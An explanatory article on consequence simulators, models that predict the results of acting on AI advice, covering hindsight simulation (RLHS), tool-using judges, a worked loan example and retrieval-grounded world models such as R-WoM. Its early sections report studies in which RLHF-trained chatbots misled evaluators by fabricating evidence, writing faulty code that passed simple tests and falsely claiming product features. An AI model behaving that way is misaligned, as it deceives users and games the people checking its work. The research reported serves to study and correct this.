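# Grounding Consequence Simulators with Retrieval, Tools, Code and Domain Models

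## What is a consequence simulator, and why is a plausible story not enough?

A consequence simulator is a language model that predicts what would follow if a person or a software agent acted on the output of an AI system. Developers can use it to judge the output by its probable results. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with 5,000 dollars of credit card debt to pay a little less each month for a while. An ordinary evaluator scores the advice from its text alone. A consequence simulator describes how the borrower fares over the next few years, and a further step turns that prediction into a score or a preference between two pieces of advice. The simulator and the scoring step together make up a consequence judge.

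Researchers call the AI model being judged the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers often train the policy on the judge's verdicts. Errors in the judge then affect the policy's behaviour as well as its evaluation, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

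Consequence simulators are a kind of language world model, which predicts the result of an action without anyone carrying it out. In *MLE-World* (2026), for example, a language model reads a machine-learning program and predicts what the terminal would print. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) applies the idea to text environments in which an agent has 40 steps to complete a task. A world model predicts what the agent will observe after an action, and a separate model, the critic, estimates the probability of success from there. The action's value is the change in that probability, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V(s) is the probability of success from state s. A consequence judge also has one part that predicts what happens and another that evaluates it. Anyone can check a predicted terminal output by running the program, but there is no equivalent way to check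 a prediction about a borrower's next five years.

### Feedback that comes too early

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce outputs with high predicted reward. They usually assume that a person prefers output A to output B with probability σ(β(R(A) − R(B))), where R is how much the person values each output, β measures how reliably the person picks the one they value more, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because human labour is slow and expensive, developers often have a strong language model compare the outputs instead, which is called LLM-as-a-judge.

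The formula assumes that people can perceive R, apart from some noise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when they cannot. They distinguish the reward developers want, which is correctness, from the approval of people with limited time and from the automatic imitation of that approval used in training. Their evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 9.4 or 6.0 percentage points on the passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The policy had learned, among other things, to fabricate supporting evidence and to write faulty code that still passed the evaluators' simple tests.

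In those tasks, an evaluator could have found the truth in a few hours. Advice is harder to evaluate because its quality depends on events that have not happened yet. An evaluator who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to forecast those events, and bases that forecast largely on what the chatbot has just said.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) formalizes this and proposes the remedy that led to the idea of a consequence simulator. It defines the value of a course of events to the user as a discounted sum, U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward from taking action aₜ in state sₜ and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The foresight value is the average of U over states drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the average of U over states drawn from a world model. If a chatbot has falsely told a customer that a television has 8K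 resolution, the foresight average is taken over worlds where it does, so the customer's rating goes up. RLHF on immediate feedback therefore rewards the policy for raising expectations.

### Hindsight simulation

The remedy is hindsight simulation, which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback on the advice. Liang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) in a marketplace, in restaurant recommendation and in advice on online courses. In all three, each item has a price and eight attributes, such as resolution, refresh rate and 3D capability for a television, or pasta freshness and the wine list for an Italian restaurant. Each attribute is favourable, unfavourable or unspecified, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible profiles per category. (The paper's description of the marketplace mentions ten candidate items, but its prompts and sample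 dialogues show the customer three.) The customer has one absolute requirement but cannot see the attributes, and so has to ask the chatbot, whose prompt contains the listing.

Liang and colleagues measured the true utility U of each conversation by a simple rule:

| What the customer does | U |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an item without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys an item with the feature, price no concern | 1 |
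| Buys an item with the feature, price a priority | price of the cheapest item with the feature ÷ price paid |

In one published example, a simulated customer wants the cheapest 8K television and can choose from three, priced at $1,860, $1,010 and $1,438. The first and third are 8K, and the resolution of the second is not listed. Buying the third scores 1, and buying the first scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The policy trained on immediate feedback recommended the second as the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it. After training with hindsight, the policy recommended the third.

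Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, played the customer in training, with no human participants. It talked to the chatbot, chose to buy one of the three options or nothing, and then stated which of two stores had served it better. It also acted as the world model that simulated the outcome. The policies were two smaller Llama models, each trained on 10,000 of these comparisons and tested on 1,200 scenarios. Liang and colleagues trained them with PPO, which updates the policy against a reward model while it generates new answers, and with DPO, which learns directly from the recorded preferences. They also varied how much of the outcome the evaluator saw, from limited information (partial hindsight) to all of it (oracle hindsight). The final scores for Llama-2-7b are below, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The oracle figures come from the first version of the paper, *RLHS*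 (2025).

| Feedback during training | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Under immediate feedback, the satisfaction rating climbed throughout training while true utility fell well below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight, both measures rose, but the rating ended far lower, as one would expect of a chatbot that sometimes has to disappoint people. A utility of 0.18 looks modest, but the maximum is below 1 when no option meets the requirement.

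A follow-up on the same marketplace data shows more clearly how immediate feedback had changed the policy's answers. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the chatbot's prompt said about whether the cheapest item had a requested feature, then counted how often the chatbot claimed that it did. After RLHF, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of answers when the listing didn't specify the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the listing showed that the feature was missing. The probabilities the model assigned to the facts changed much less than its claims did, so the training seems to have weakened the link between the two while leaving the model's information about the products largely intact.

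Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios, with each person using one of the two kinds of chatbot. At the end of the conversation, people rated the chatbots about equally, 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. Once they learned whether the item met their requirement, the RLHF rating dropped to 2.65 while the RLHS rating barely changed, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for RLHF and 0.43 for RLHS, and 64% of the RLHF group regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the RLHS group. This is good evidence that simulated feedback can train a policy to benefit real people, at least when they are making hypothetical purchases with one fixed requirement.

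Even here, judging in hindsight can miss a failure. In one published example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. That purchase scores about 0.81 under the utility rule. But a buyer who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain, because the outcome they see doesn't include the cheaper dishwasher.

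### The table behind the outcomes

The outcomes in all three settings come from a fixed table of attributes. Whether the television has 8K resolution is one cell of that table, and a simulated outcome is correct if it matches the cell. The first version of *RLHS* gives the evaluator "ground truth information about the outcome". The current version has the world model simulate the outcome instead, and Liang and colleagues stress that the method needs no privileged information about real results. They also argue that the simulator's errors do no systematic harm because the errors are independent of the policy's output.

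Their comparison of simulators is consistent with this. When they replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the world model with the 7-billion-parameter policy model, the simulated outcomes became less accurate, yet true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The drop was more likely small because the task is narrow than because accuracy hardly matters. A question such as "does this set have 8K resolution?" leaves little room for invention, and a simulator that answers it correctly somewhat more often than not gives useful feedback.

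The paper's theory does not settle the matter either. Its central lemma shows that if the simulation stops after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 2.2 after 20 steps and about 0.09 after 50. A long enough simulation makes it as small as one likes. But the bound covers only the error from leaving out later events. It assumes that the simulated events follow the world's real dynamics, so running the simulation longer does not correct a mistake at an earlier step.

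No table lists the outcomes of advice about debt, medicine or law. The borrower from the beginning owes 5,000 dollars at 2% interest a month. Paying 150 dollars a month clears the debt in 56 months and costs about 3,320 dollars in interest. Paying 120 dollars a month takes 91 months and costs about 5,860. If a simulator writes "the lower payment gave her some breathing room, and she cleared the card about a year later than planned", the sentence is believable but wrong by almost two years, and that error may well change the verdict on the advice. To get the case right, the simulator needs facts (the card's actual rate and terms), arithmetic, and some idea of human behaviour, such as whether this borrower will keep up the payments. Simulating advice about stroke prevention similarly requires knowing the patient's risk of stroke, how a drug changes that risk, and how many patients stop taking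 the drug within a few months.

A language model working alone draws all of this from memory, meaning what its parameters retain from its training text. That memory is often good. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a recent language world model for software agents, includes a sample in which the model simulates a computer terminal and gets exact byte counts by enumerating the characters one by one, though a single sample does not establish an error rate. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across cases. *MLE-World* keeps failed runs in its training data because a world model that has seen only clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where accuracy matters most. A consequence simulator may have the same weakness with bad advice, which may be the case it has least often seen followed through to its results.

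A judge that prefers the more convincing of two invented futures is much like the evaluators of Wen and colleagues, who approved the more convincing of two answers. In hindsight simulation, the simulator makes the forecast instead of the evaluator, and the evaluator's verdict can be no better than that forecast.

### Grounding

Grounding means making part of the prediction depend on a source outside the language model. Simulators use four kinds of source, all of which could help in the borrower's case. Documents supply facts through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts or the web and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The simulator can then read the card's terms instead of guessing them. Calculators supply arithmetic through tool calls, which are structured requests from the language model to an outside program that sends back its result. Code goes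 further, since the simulator can write or run a program that steps through the debt month by month under several payment plans. The fourth source is the domain model, a separately tested model or formula for one field, such as a tax calculator or a score that estimates a patient's risk of stroke.

Some recent systems ground their predictions in real results, though outside the field of personal advice. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict how well proposed research experiments will turn out, and uses those predictions to reward the policy that proposes them. The predicting model's input includes records of real experiments, and the system adds to them by running a few of the proposals that the model rated highest. This is possible because experiments on language models can be run, whereas the system could not run an experiment to find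 out whether a particular borrower will lose her job in March.

Every grounded simulator leaves a residual, the part of a prediction that no available source or tool can check. The card's interest rate is in a document and the payoff date can be calculated, but the language model has to guess whether she keeps paying unless there is a tested model of repayment behaviour for people like her. The case for grounding therefore depends on how much each kind of source improves the accuracy of predicted consequences, and on how much of what decides the verdict is still in the residual.

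## How does a judge with tools work, step by step?

Suppose a household owes $20,000 on credit cards at 22% annual interest. A chatbot advises it to pay off the cards with a 60-month loan at 11%. The lender charges a 4% fee and adds it to the principal, the amount on which the household pays interest. A consequence judge must score this advice by its likely results.

A judge with tools follows seven steps. It extracts the facts of the case, lists what else it needs to know, chooses a source or tool, fills in the tool's inputs, reads the result, writes the predicted outcome and gives a verdict. An outside program runs only between the fourth and fifth steps. A language model writes nearly everything else, including the inputs, so the program's arithmetic can be correct while the text before or after it is wrong.

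### Gathering evidence before the verdict

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give a formal version of the difference between this judge and an ordinary one. An ordinary judge computes

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation (here, the advice), C is the material that comes with it, such as a scoring guide, and ŷ is the verdict. Any fact missing from x and C has to come from the model's memory. A judge that gathers evidence repeats a cycle before it decides:

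aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  and at the end ŷ = g(s_T)

The state sₜ is everything the judge has on record at step t, beginning with the advice and its context. The judge uses its own rule π, which is not the policy under evaluation, to pick an action aₜ, such as a search or a calculation. Ω carries out the action and returns an observation oₜ, and u adds it to the record. After T steps, g turns the record into a verdict. In the household's case, a₀ might be a call to a loan calculator and o₀ the monthly payment.

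To count as an Agent-as-a-Judge, a system must carry out at least one check and use its result. The check can obtain evidence, test a specific point, or reconsider a judgement using another check's findings. A single document lookup qualifies, even if it happens the same way every time. Having five copies of a model score the advice and then vote does not qualify, even if each copy has a different persona. The definition also includes debates between language models that use no outside information, so an agentic judge is not necessarily grounded.

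You et al. mostly had in mind things that already exist when the judge looks at them, such as a program, a report or the log of an agent's actions. The results of the household's decision do not exist yet, so in a consequence judge the last function, g, covers both prediction and scoring.

### Extracting the facts and listing the unknowns

In the first step, before any calculation, the language model turns a conversation into a list that a program can use. In *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025), the judge writes down all the known conditions of a problem and its final objective, then splits the proposed solution into explicit steps. For the household, the conditions are the $20,000 balance, the two interest rates, the 60 months and the 4% fee. The objective is to get out of debt at the lowest cost.

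The judge also has to leave some things out. *RLHS* suggests excluding the conversation from the prompt of the model that simulates the outcome, so that the chatbot's wording cannot influence the simulation. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model condenses the agent's record, keeping what appeared on the screen and what the agent did, and discarding its plans, which may contain mistakes. In the loan example, the judge would keep the loan's terms and the decision to take it, and drop the chatbot's assurance that the household will soon be debt-free. But if the chatbot misquoted the interest rate and the judge copies it from the conversation, the mistake goes into every later calculation. The lender's own document is a better source for the rate.

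Next the language model writes down what it would need to know to predict the outcome. *EvoBelief* (2026), which studies agents that learn rules from experience, includes this step in its prompt. For a proposed action, the predictor must fill in a form with the expected outcome, the expected observable change, whether the action is feasible, and one critical unknown, if any. It may cite only the rules it has received. After the agent acts, the model reports whether the prediction matched, but ordinary code determines whether the result counts as evidence for a rule. A consequence judge can use the same form but not the later comparison, because the household's result arrives years after the verdict.

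A good list for the household has four items: the loan's monthly payment, its total cost, what the household would have paid if it had kept the cards, and whether it will start using the cards again once they are paid off. A judge can easily overlook the last item, which concerns behaviour, because nothing in the conversation raises it. You et al. note that a plan aimed at the wrong claim can produce a verdict that looks well supported. A judge that omits the fourth item could do everything else correctly and still misjudge the advice.

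### Choosing a source or tool

For each item on the list, the judge needs a source. You and colleagues distinguish four ways of selecting one.

The simplest way to choose a tool is a fixed rule based on the type of question. A calculation goes to a code interpreter and a factual claim to a search engine. You et al. put the judge in *VerifiAgent* in this category because it matches tools to types of reasoning. But *VerifiAgent* (Han et al.) describes a looser process, in which the language model picks the tool itself and keeps making calls until it has enough to check the answer. The boundary between fixed rules and letting the model choose is evidently not sharp.

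Other judges rely on the language model by default and call a tool when the evidence looks weak. The survey's example is the judge in *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compares two long answers to the same question. At each step the model either calls a tool, whose result the system adds to the record, or stops and names the better answer. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often chatbots invent facts over several turns of conversation, shows how such a judge can decide when to stop. Its judge breaks an answer into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, fetches five candidate sources and decides whether they are enough to verify the claim. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again. It sets aside claims for which it can't find enough evidence. The weakness of this approach is that the model decides whether it needs help, so one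 that confidently misremembers a typical loan fee may not look it up.

Selection can also depend on earlier results. In the household's case, the judge must get the monthly loan payment from the calculator before it can work out how long paying the same amount each month would take to clear the cards.

In active probing, the judge runs a test or acts on the environment to produce evidence that did not exist before. Cui and colleagues built such a judge for computer tasks. In their example, an agent is told to buy a book. The judge first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If these are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the interface itself only if those are inconclusive too. For example, it can open the shop's order page to see whether the book is there.

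Checking the order page is much easier than buying the book. Cui and colleagues measured the difference by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles. As the agent, it completed 55.9% of the tasks on a desktop benchmark, in 28.5 steps on average. As the judge, it assessed 83.1% of them correctly, in 17.4 steps. The judge took fewer steps, but the two percentages are not quite comparable, because guessing at random between success and failure would be right about half the time. A judge can't look up the outcome of a prediction about the household's next five years, but with permission it could open the household's recent card statements to see whether spending has been falling, which would be useful evidence about its habits.

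You et al. also counted the tools in a hand-labeled sample of 34 tool-using judges, recording each type of tool once per judge, for 60 uses in total. Half of the judges (17) run code, 13 search the web, and 8 search a fixed collection of documents or records. Models that interpret images account for 7 uses, solvers and calculators for 5, and image operations, command-line access, control of a graphical interface and translation for the other 10. None of the nine categories covers tested predictive models of a particular field, such as a stroke-risk score or a model of loan default.

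The sample isn't exhaustive, but its makeup makes sense because developers have mostly built these judges to evaluate code, mathematics and factual claims, which a program or document can often check. Even on these tasks, judges with tools don't uniformly outperform judges that only reason in the survey's benchmark comparison. A consequence judge built from the usual tools would have a calculator for the loan and a search engine for its terms, but nothing designed to predict how the household behaves.

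### Filling in the inputs and reading the result

The standard formula for the monthly payment on a loan is

payment = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where P is the principal, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. The language model has to supply all three. The fee brings the principal to $20,800, the monthly rate is 0.11/12, or about 0.917%, and n is 60. The calculator returns $452.24 a month, which comes to $27,135 over five years.

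*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023) found, across hundreds of experiments, that tools typically brought little gain to models that learned to call them from a few examples in the prompt, chiefly because the models passed them incorrect arguments. Models have since become far better at this, but a calculator still computes with whatever numbers it is given. If the model enters the yearly rate of 0.11 as though it were monthly, the payment comes out at about $2,290, which is absurd enough for the model to notice. If it forgets the fee, the payment comes out at $434.85, which looks reasonable but understates the cost of the loan by more than $1,000.

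How the model reads a result, and whether it asks for one in the first place, depends on its training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to alternate between reasoning and code. Its record grows by three pieces in each round:

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ reasoningₖ ⊕ codeₖ ⊕ resultₖ

where ⊕ means appending text. The model writes the reasoning and the code, and a Python interpreter returns the result. When the code fails, the system passes back only the last line of the error message. Xu and colleagues excluded the interpreter's results from the text that the model learns to produce, so that it would not memorize outputs instead of using them.

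The paper's reward gives a correct verdict 1 only if the output has the right format and the code ran without errors in at most three calls. Otherwise a correct verdict earns 0.1. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge loses the full reward if it calls a tool at all. This rule is meant to discourage pointless calls, and for most conversation it probably does. But a request for advice about debt could easily fall under general helpfulness, so a judge trained this way might learn to estimate the cost of a loan instead of calculating it.

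With the loan payment on the record, the judge can write code for the comparison. It needs to know how many months the household would take to clear its cards if it paid the same amount:

months = −ln(1 − B·i / M) / ln(1 + i)

Here B is the $20,000 balance, i is the monthly card rate of 0.22/12, and M is the payment of $452.24. The result is 91.6, which means 91 full payments and a last one of about $290. The balance falls slowly because the first month's interest is $367, which leaves $86 of the payment to reduce the debt.

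| | Loan | Cards, same monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $452.24 | $452.24 |
| Months to clear the debt | 60 | 92 |
| Total paid | $27,135 | $41,444 |
| Paid beyond the original $20,000 | $7,135 | $21,444 |

The loan saves about $14,300. Because the payments are equal, all of the saving comes after the fifth year, in the 32 months when the household would still have been paying off its cards. A simulation that stopped after 60 months and compared only the money paid would show no difference. To show one, it would also have to count the debt left at that point, about $10,800 on the cards.

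The comparison also depends on a monthly card payment that the language model made up, because the case doesn't include what the household would pay if it kept the cards. At $600 a month, the household would clear the cards in 52 months for about $31,200, and the difference between that total and the loan's would be only about $4,100.

### What the payment formula leaves out

The formula covers the old debt but has no term for new borrowing. Once the loan has paid off the cards, the household can borrow on them again, up to their old limits, unless it closes them.

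Suppose it puts $13,000 back on the cards right after taking the loan, at the same 22%, and carries that balance for the five years, paying only the interest. It would pay 13,000 × 0.22 × 5 = $14,300 in interest, which cancels the whole saving. The table below repeats the calculation for other amounts.

| New card balance | Interest over five years | Net saving from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $14,300 |
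| $5,000 | $5,500 | $8,800 |
| $13,000 | $14,300 | about $0 |
| $20,000 | $22,000 | −$7,700 |

These figures leave out the new balance because the household has bought something with it, although it still owes that money at the end. In the $13,000 case, the household also pays more each month. The loan payment and $238 in card interest come to about $690, compared with $452 if it had never taken the advice.

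The break-even point depends on two assumptions. The first is that a dollar in year eight counts as much as a dollar now. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the saving shrinks to about $10,400 because it comes late, and a new balance of about $10,700 cancels it. The second is that the new balance appears at once. If it grows evenly from zero to $13,000 over the five years, the interest is about $7,150, and the household keeps half of its saving.

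A calculator can compute any of these numbers, but it can't determine which one applies, because that depends on how much this household will spend on its cards and when. That future spending is the residual in this case, and it is large enough to reverse the verdict.

### Writing the outcome and giving the verdict

The judge's record now contains the terms, the two totals and perhaps a break-even figure. The language model uses this record to write the predicted outcome, but the numbers the tools returned are consistent with more than one outcome. The household might pay $452 a month, clear its debt in five years and save $14,300, or it might use the cards again within a year and end up with two debts.

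A judge can sample many rollouts, or give each possibility a probability, instead of committing to a single story. In the simplest case, the household either leaves the cards alone or immediately runs them back up to $20,000. If q is the probability that it runs them up, the expected saving is 14,300 − 22,000q, so the loan is worth taking on average only if q is below about 65%. The judge can do this calculation with a tool, but without a tested model of borrowers, q is an untested estimate from the language model. Sampling a hundred rollouts and counting how often the cards fill up again makes that estimate more precise, but not necessarily closer to how often real households run their cards back up.

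The verdict is usually short. Hu and colleagues' judge ends with the letter of the better answer and a brief explanation. Xu and colleagues' judge puts a score or a preference between tags so that a program can extract it. Cui and colleagues' judge returns success or failure, along with low, medium or high confidence.

Han and colleagues calculate a confidence score from the language model's own probabilities. If p(t) is the log probability of the verdict word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", the score is

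V = exp(p(t)) / Σₖ exp(p(tₖ))

where the sum runs over the five likeliest words at that position. The score is therefore the verdict word's share of the probability among those five. It measures how strongly the model leans towards its verdict, given what is on the record. For the loan, it could be close to 1 even if the judge had never considered whether the household would use its cards again.

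## Does retrieved documentation make predicted outcomes more accurate?

The outcome of the household's loan won't be known for years, so that case can't show whether reading the lender's terms improved the prediction. This is easier to test on websites and desktop software, because the screen that appears after an agent clicks a button is the true outcome of the click. Software also comes with manuals, so researchers can give a simulator the manual and check whether its predictions become more accurate, or at least lead to better choices.

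*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo et al., 2025) builds a simulator of this kind for agents that operate a computer. At each step the policy proposes a few actions, the simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a judge picks the one to carry out. This judge compares actions before the agent takes one, whereas the household's judge scores finished advice.

### How R-WoM uses tutorials

R-WoM, short for retrieval-augmented world model, draws on more than 30,000 passages from WikiHow and the official documentation of programs such as Chrome, GIMP, LibreOffice and GitLab. Before the search, a language model rewrites the task as a clear question. For example, "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about how to fork the ChatGPT repository in GitLab, because the short version tends to bring up general guides to forking. The model also replaces personal details, such as file names, with general descriptions.

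A search program then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question. Closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to usefulness, so a language model reorders the passages by how useful they are for the task (reranking). The top five go into the simulator's input. These five included the right passage for more than 85% of tasks on one benchmark and more than 90% on the other.

For each proposed action, the simulator writes a rollout of several future states in one pass of reasoning. WebDreamer, an earlier simulator without retrieval, calls the policy and the simulator in turn for every simulated step, which used about three times as much input text. R-WoM's prompt tells the simulator to refer to a tutorial where it matches the situation and to rely on its own knowledge where it doesn't. In simplified notation, the procedure is

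τⱼ = W(o, aⱼ; E),  a* = argmaxⱼ R(τⱼ, g; E)

where o is the current screen, aⱼ is the j-th proposed action, E is the set of retrieved passages, τⱼ is the rollout, g is the goal and R is the judge's estimate of how well the rollout serves the goal. The passages E appear twice. The simulator reads them to predict, and the judge reads them again to choose, with an instruction to favour actions that follow the tutorials' standard operations.

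The judge also ranks the rollouts against one another. WebDreamer scores each rollout separately, giving 0 for failure, 0.5 for progress and 1 for success, so plausible rollouts can easily tie. When Mei and colleagues used absolute scores like these in R-WoM instead, its success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 39.1% to 36.5%.

### What the probes measured

Mei and colleagues also tested three language models on the separate abilities that a simulator needs. The figures below are percentages correct.

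| Probe | Samples | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the true next state out of two | 100 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Pick the more promising of two sequences | 98 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Write a plan that agrees with the reference procedure, without retrieval | 40 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| The same, with retrieval | 40 | 90 | 85 | 95 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two probes, and recognising the right screen is easier than describing it from scratch. Retrieval had a more striking effect on whole plans. It raised the number of acceptable plans from Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 26 to 38 out of 40, a change too large to attribute to the small sample.

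But the reference procedures come from tutorials too. For each task, annotators picked the relevant passage from the documentation, and a language model rejected any plan whose button names, locations or order of operations conflicted with that passage. A model with retrieval often had the same passage in its input. The probe therefore shows that models can follow a tutorial they are given, but not whether the tutorial is right about the software. It may also reject a plan that reaches the goal through a different menu.

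The next-state probe would have been a more direct test, but Mei and colleagues ran it only without tutorials. The rest of their evidence that documentation improves prediction is indirect because it comes from the number of tasks agents complete.

### Tasks completed with and without tutorials

The R-WoM experiments used two benchmarks, OSWorld for tasks in desktop programs and WebArena for tasks on websites such as shops and forums. They compared R-WoM with a plain agent, an agent that reads retrieved passages before it acts, and WebDreamer. The results are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

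| Benchmark and model | Plain agent | Retrieval alone | Ungrounded simulator | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
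| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

R-WoM scores highest in every row. The paper's headline improvement of 23.4% is the relative increase from 31.2 to 38.5 in the third row, which is 7.3 percentage points, or about six more tasks out of 87. On WebArena with the same model, R-WoM leads retrieval alone by less than two points.

Only part of R-WoM's lead over WebDreamer comes from the tutorials, since R-WoM also writes its rollouts in one pass and ranks them. The comparison of scoring methods suggests that ranking accounts for about a third of the lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

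WebDreamer stopped improving after about two simulated steps and then got worse, probably because each prediction starts from the previous predicted screen, so errors build up. R-WoM, which retrieves tutorials, kept improving up to about three steps before it declined. The tutorials seem to have delayed the build-up of errors by about one step.

The choice of tasks also favours R-WoM. Mei and colleagues picked 87 of OSWorld's 361 tasks (85 in their appendix) because documentation exists for them. For tasks without documentation, they had a language model write about 1,300 tutorials from 2,000 recorded computer sessions that did not overlap with the test tasks. R-WoM still came first, but by less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it led the best alternative by 2.9 points, compared with 5.8 on the documented tasks. These results call for caution because all four methods score exactly 3.57 points higher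 with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would be very unlikely in separate runs.

### Separating the tutorial from the simulation

R-WoM's experiments never gave the judge a tutorial without also giving it a rollout. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that condition in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, using their own implementation of R-WoM and newer Qwen models. They paired each of 360 OSWorld tasks with one tutorial. People found 110 of the tutorials and tested them by following them to complete the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web and looking at the task's opening screen.

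They also built a simulator that predicted the next screens perfectly. For each proposed action, it saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out the action, took real screenshots of what followed and restored the saved state. The table gives success rates in percent, with a limit of 50 actions per task.

| What the policy and judge had | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorial, no rollout | 47.4 | 65.1 |
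| Tutorial for the judge only | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| Tutorial for the judge only, two-step text rollouts (R-WoM) | 48.0 | 65.5 |
| Tutorial for both | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Tutorial for both, two-step text rollouts | 51.5 | 70.2 |
| Tutorial for both, two steps of real future screenshots | 57.7 | 70.1 |

Reading the tutorial helped, mostly by improving the actions the policy proposed. Neither simulated nor real outcomes added to that improvement. Most of R-WoM's original gain also disappeared. Its original design, in which only the simulator and judge read the tutorial, beat the version with no tutorial and no rollout by less than a point with both models.

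Without any tutorial, showing Qwen3-VL-32B two steps of real future screenshots did raise its success rate, from 47.4% to 50.6%, and from 43.8% to 48.0% when the limit was 15 actions. Documentation and simulation therefore seem to be partial substitutes here, since a tutorial that explains what a button does already gives the judge most of the information a rollout would.

To find out why accurate futures helped so little, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. In the most common failure, the policy and judge wrongly treated the task as complete. In the second most common, the judge could not identify from the future screens which action made progress. No human annotators did the sorting, so it may contain errors, but it fits the success rates. For consequence judges in general, a better prediction improves the verdict only if the scoring step can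 use it.

The two studies can't be fully reconciled. Mei and colleagues got their largest gains on OSWorld with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while the replication used smaller models from a single family. Nguyen and colleagues report that the original set of OSWorld tasks isn't public. A judge trained to reason about rollouts might also use them better than the untrained judges did. Still, the replication is better evidence about where the gain comes from, because it includes the comparison missing from the original study and has about four times as many desktop tasks.

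There is also good evidence that documentation itself is useful, especially where a model knows little. On 169 tasks in specialised scientific software, tutorials raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B with a judge from 30.4% to 48.3%. On the 110 tasks that had both kinds of tutorial, generated tutorials worked about as well as human-tested ones. A human checker preferred the generated tutorial in 17 of 20 sampled pairs. However, these tutorials named the files and buttons each task involved, so they were closer to worked solutions than to ordinary manuals. Gains this large may not carry over to a judge that has only general documentation.

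### Documentation or past experience

Simulators can also retrieve records of past transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that followed.

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, which uses a language model to generate web pages and phone screens for training agents, and fixed rules to handle simple actions such as scrolling. The simulator draws on a collection of recorded transitions, 1,647 from WebArena and 683 from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. A keyword search over the action history narrows the collection, a language model picks the closest histories, and a second keyword search that also considers the current screen selects one transition. The simulator is given the resulting screen from that transition as a reference when it writes the new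 one.

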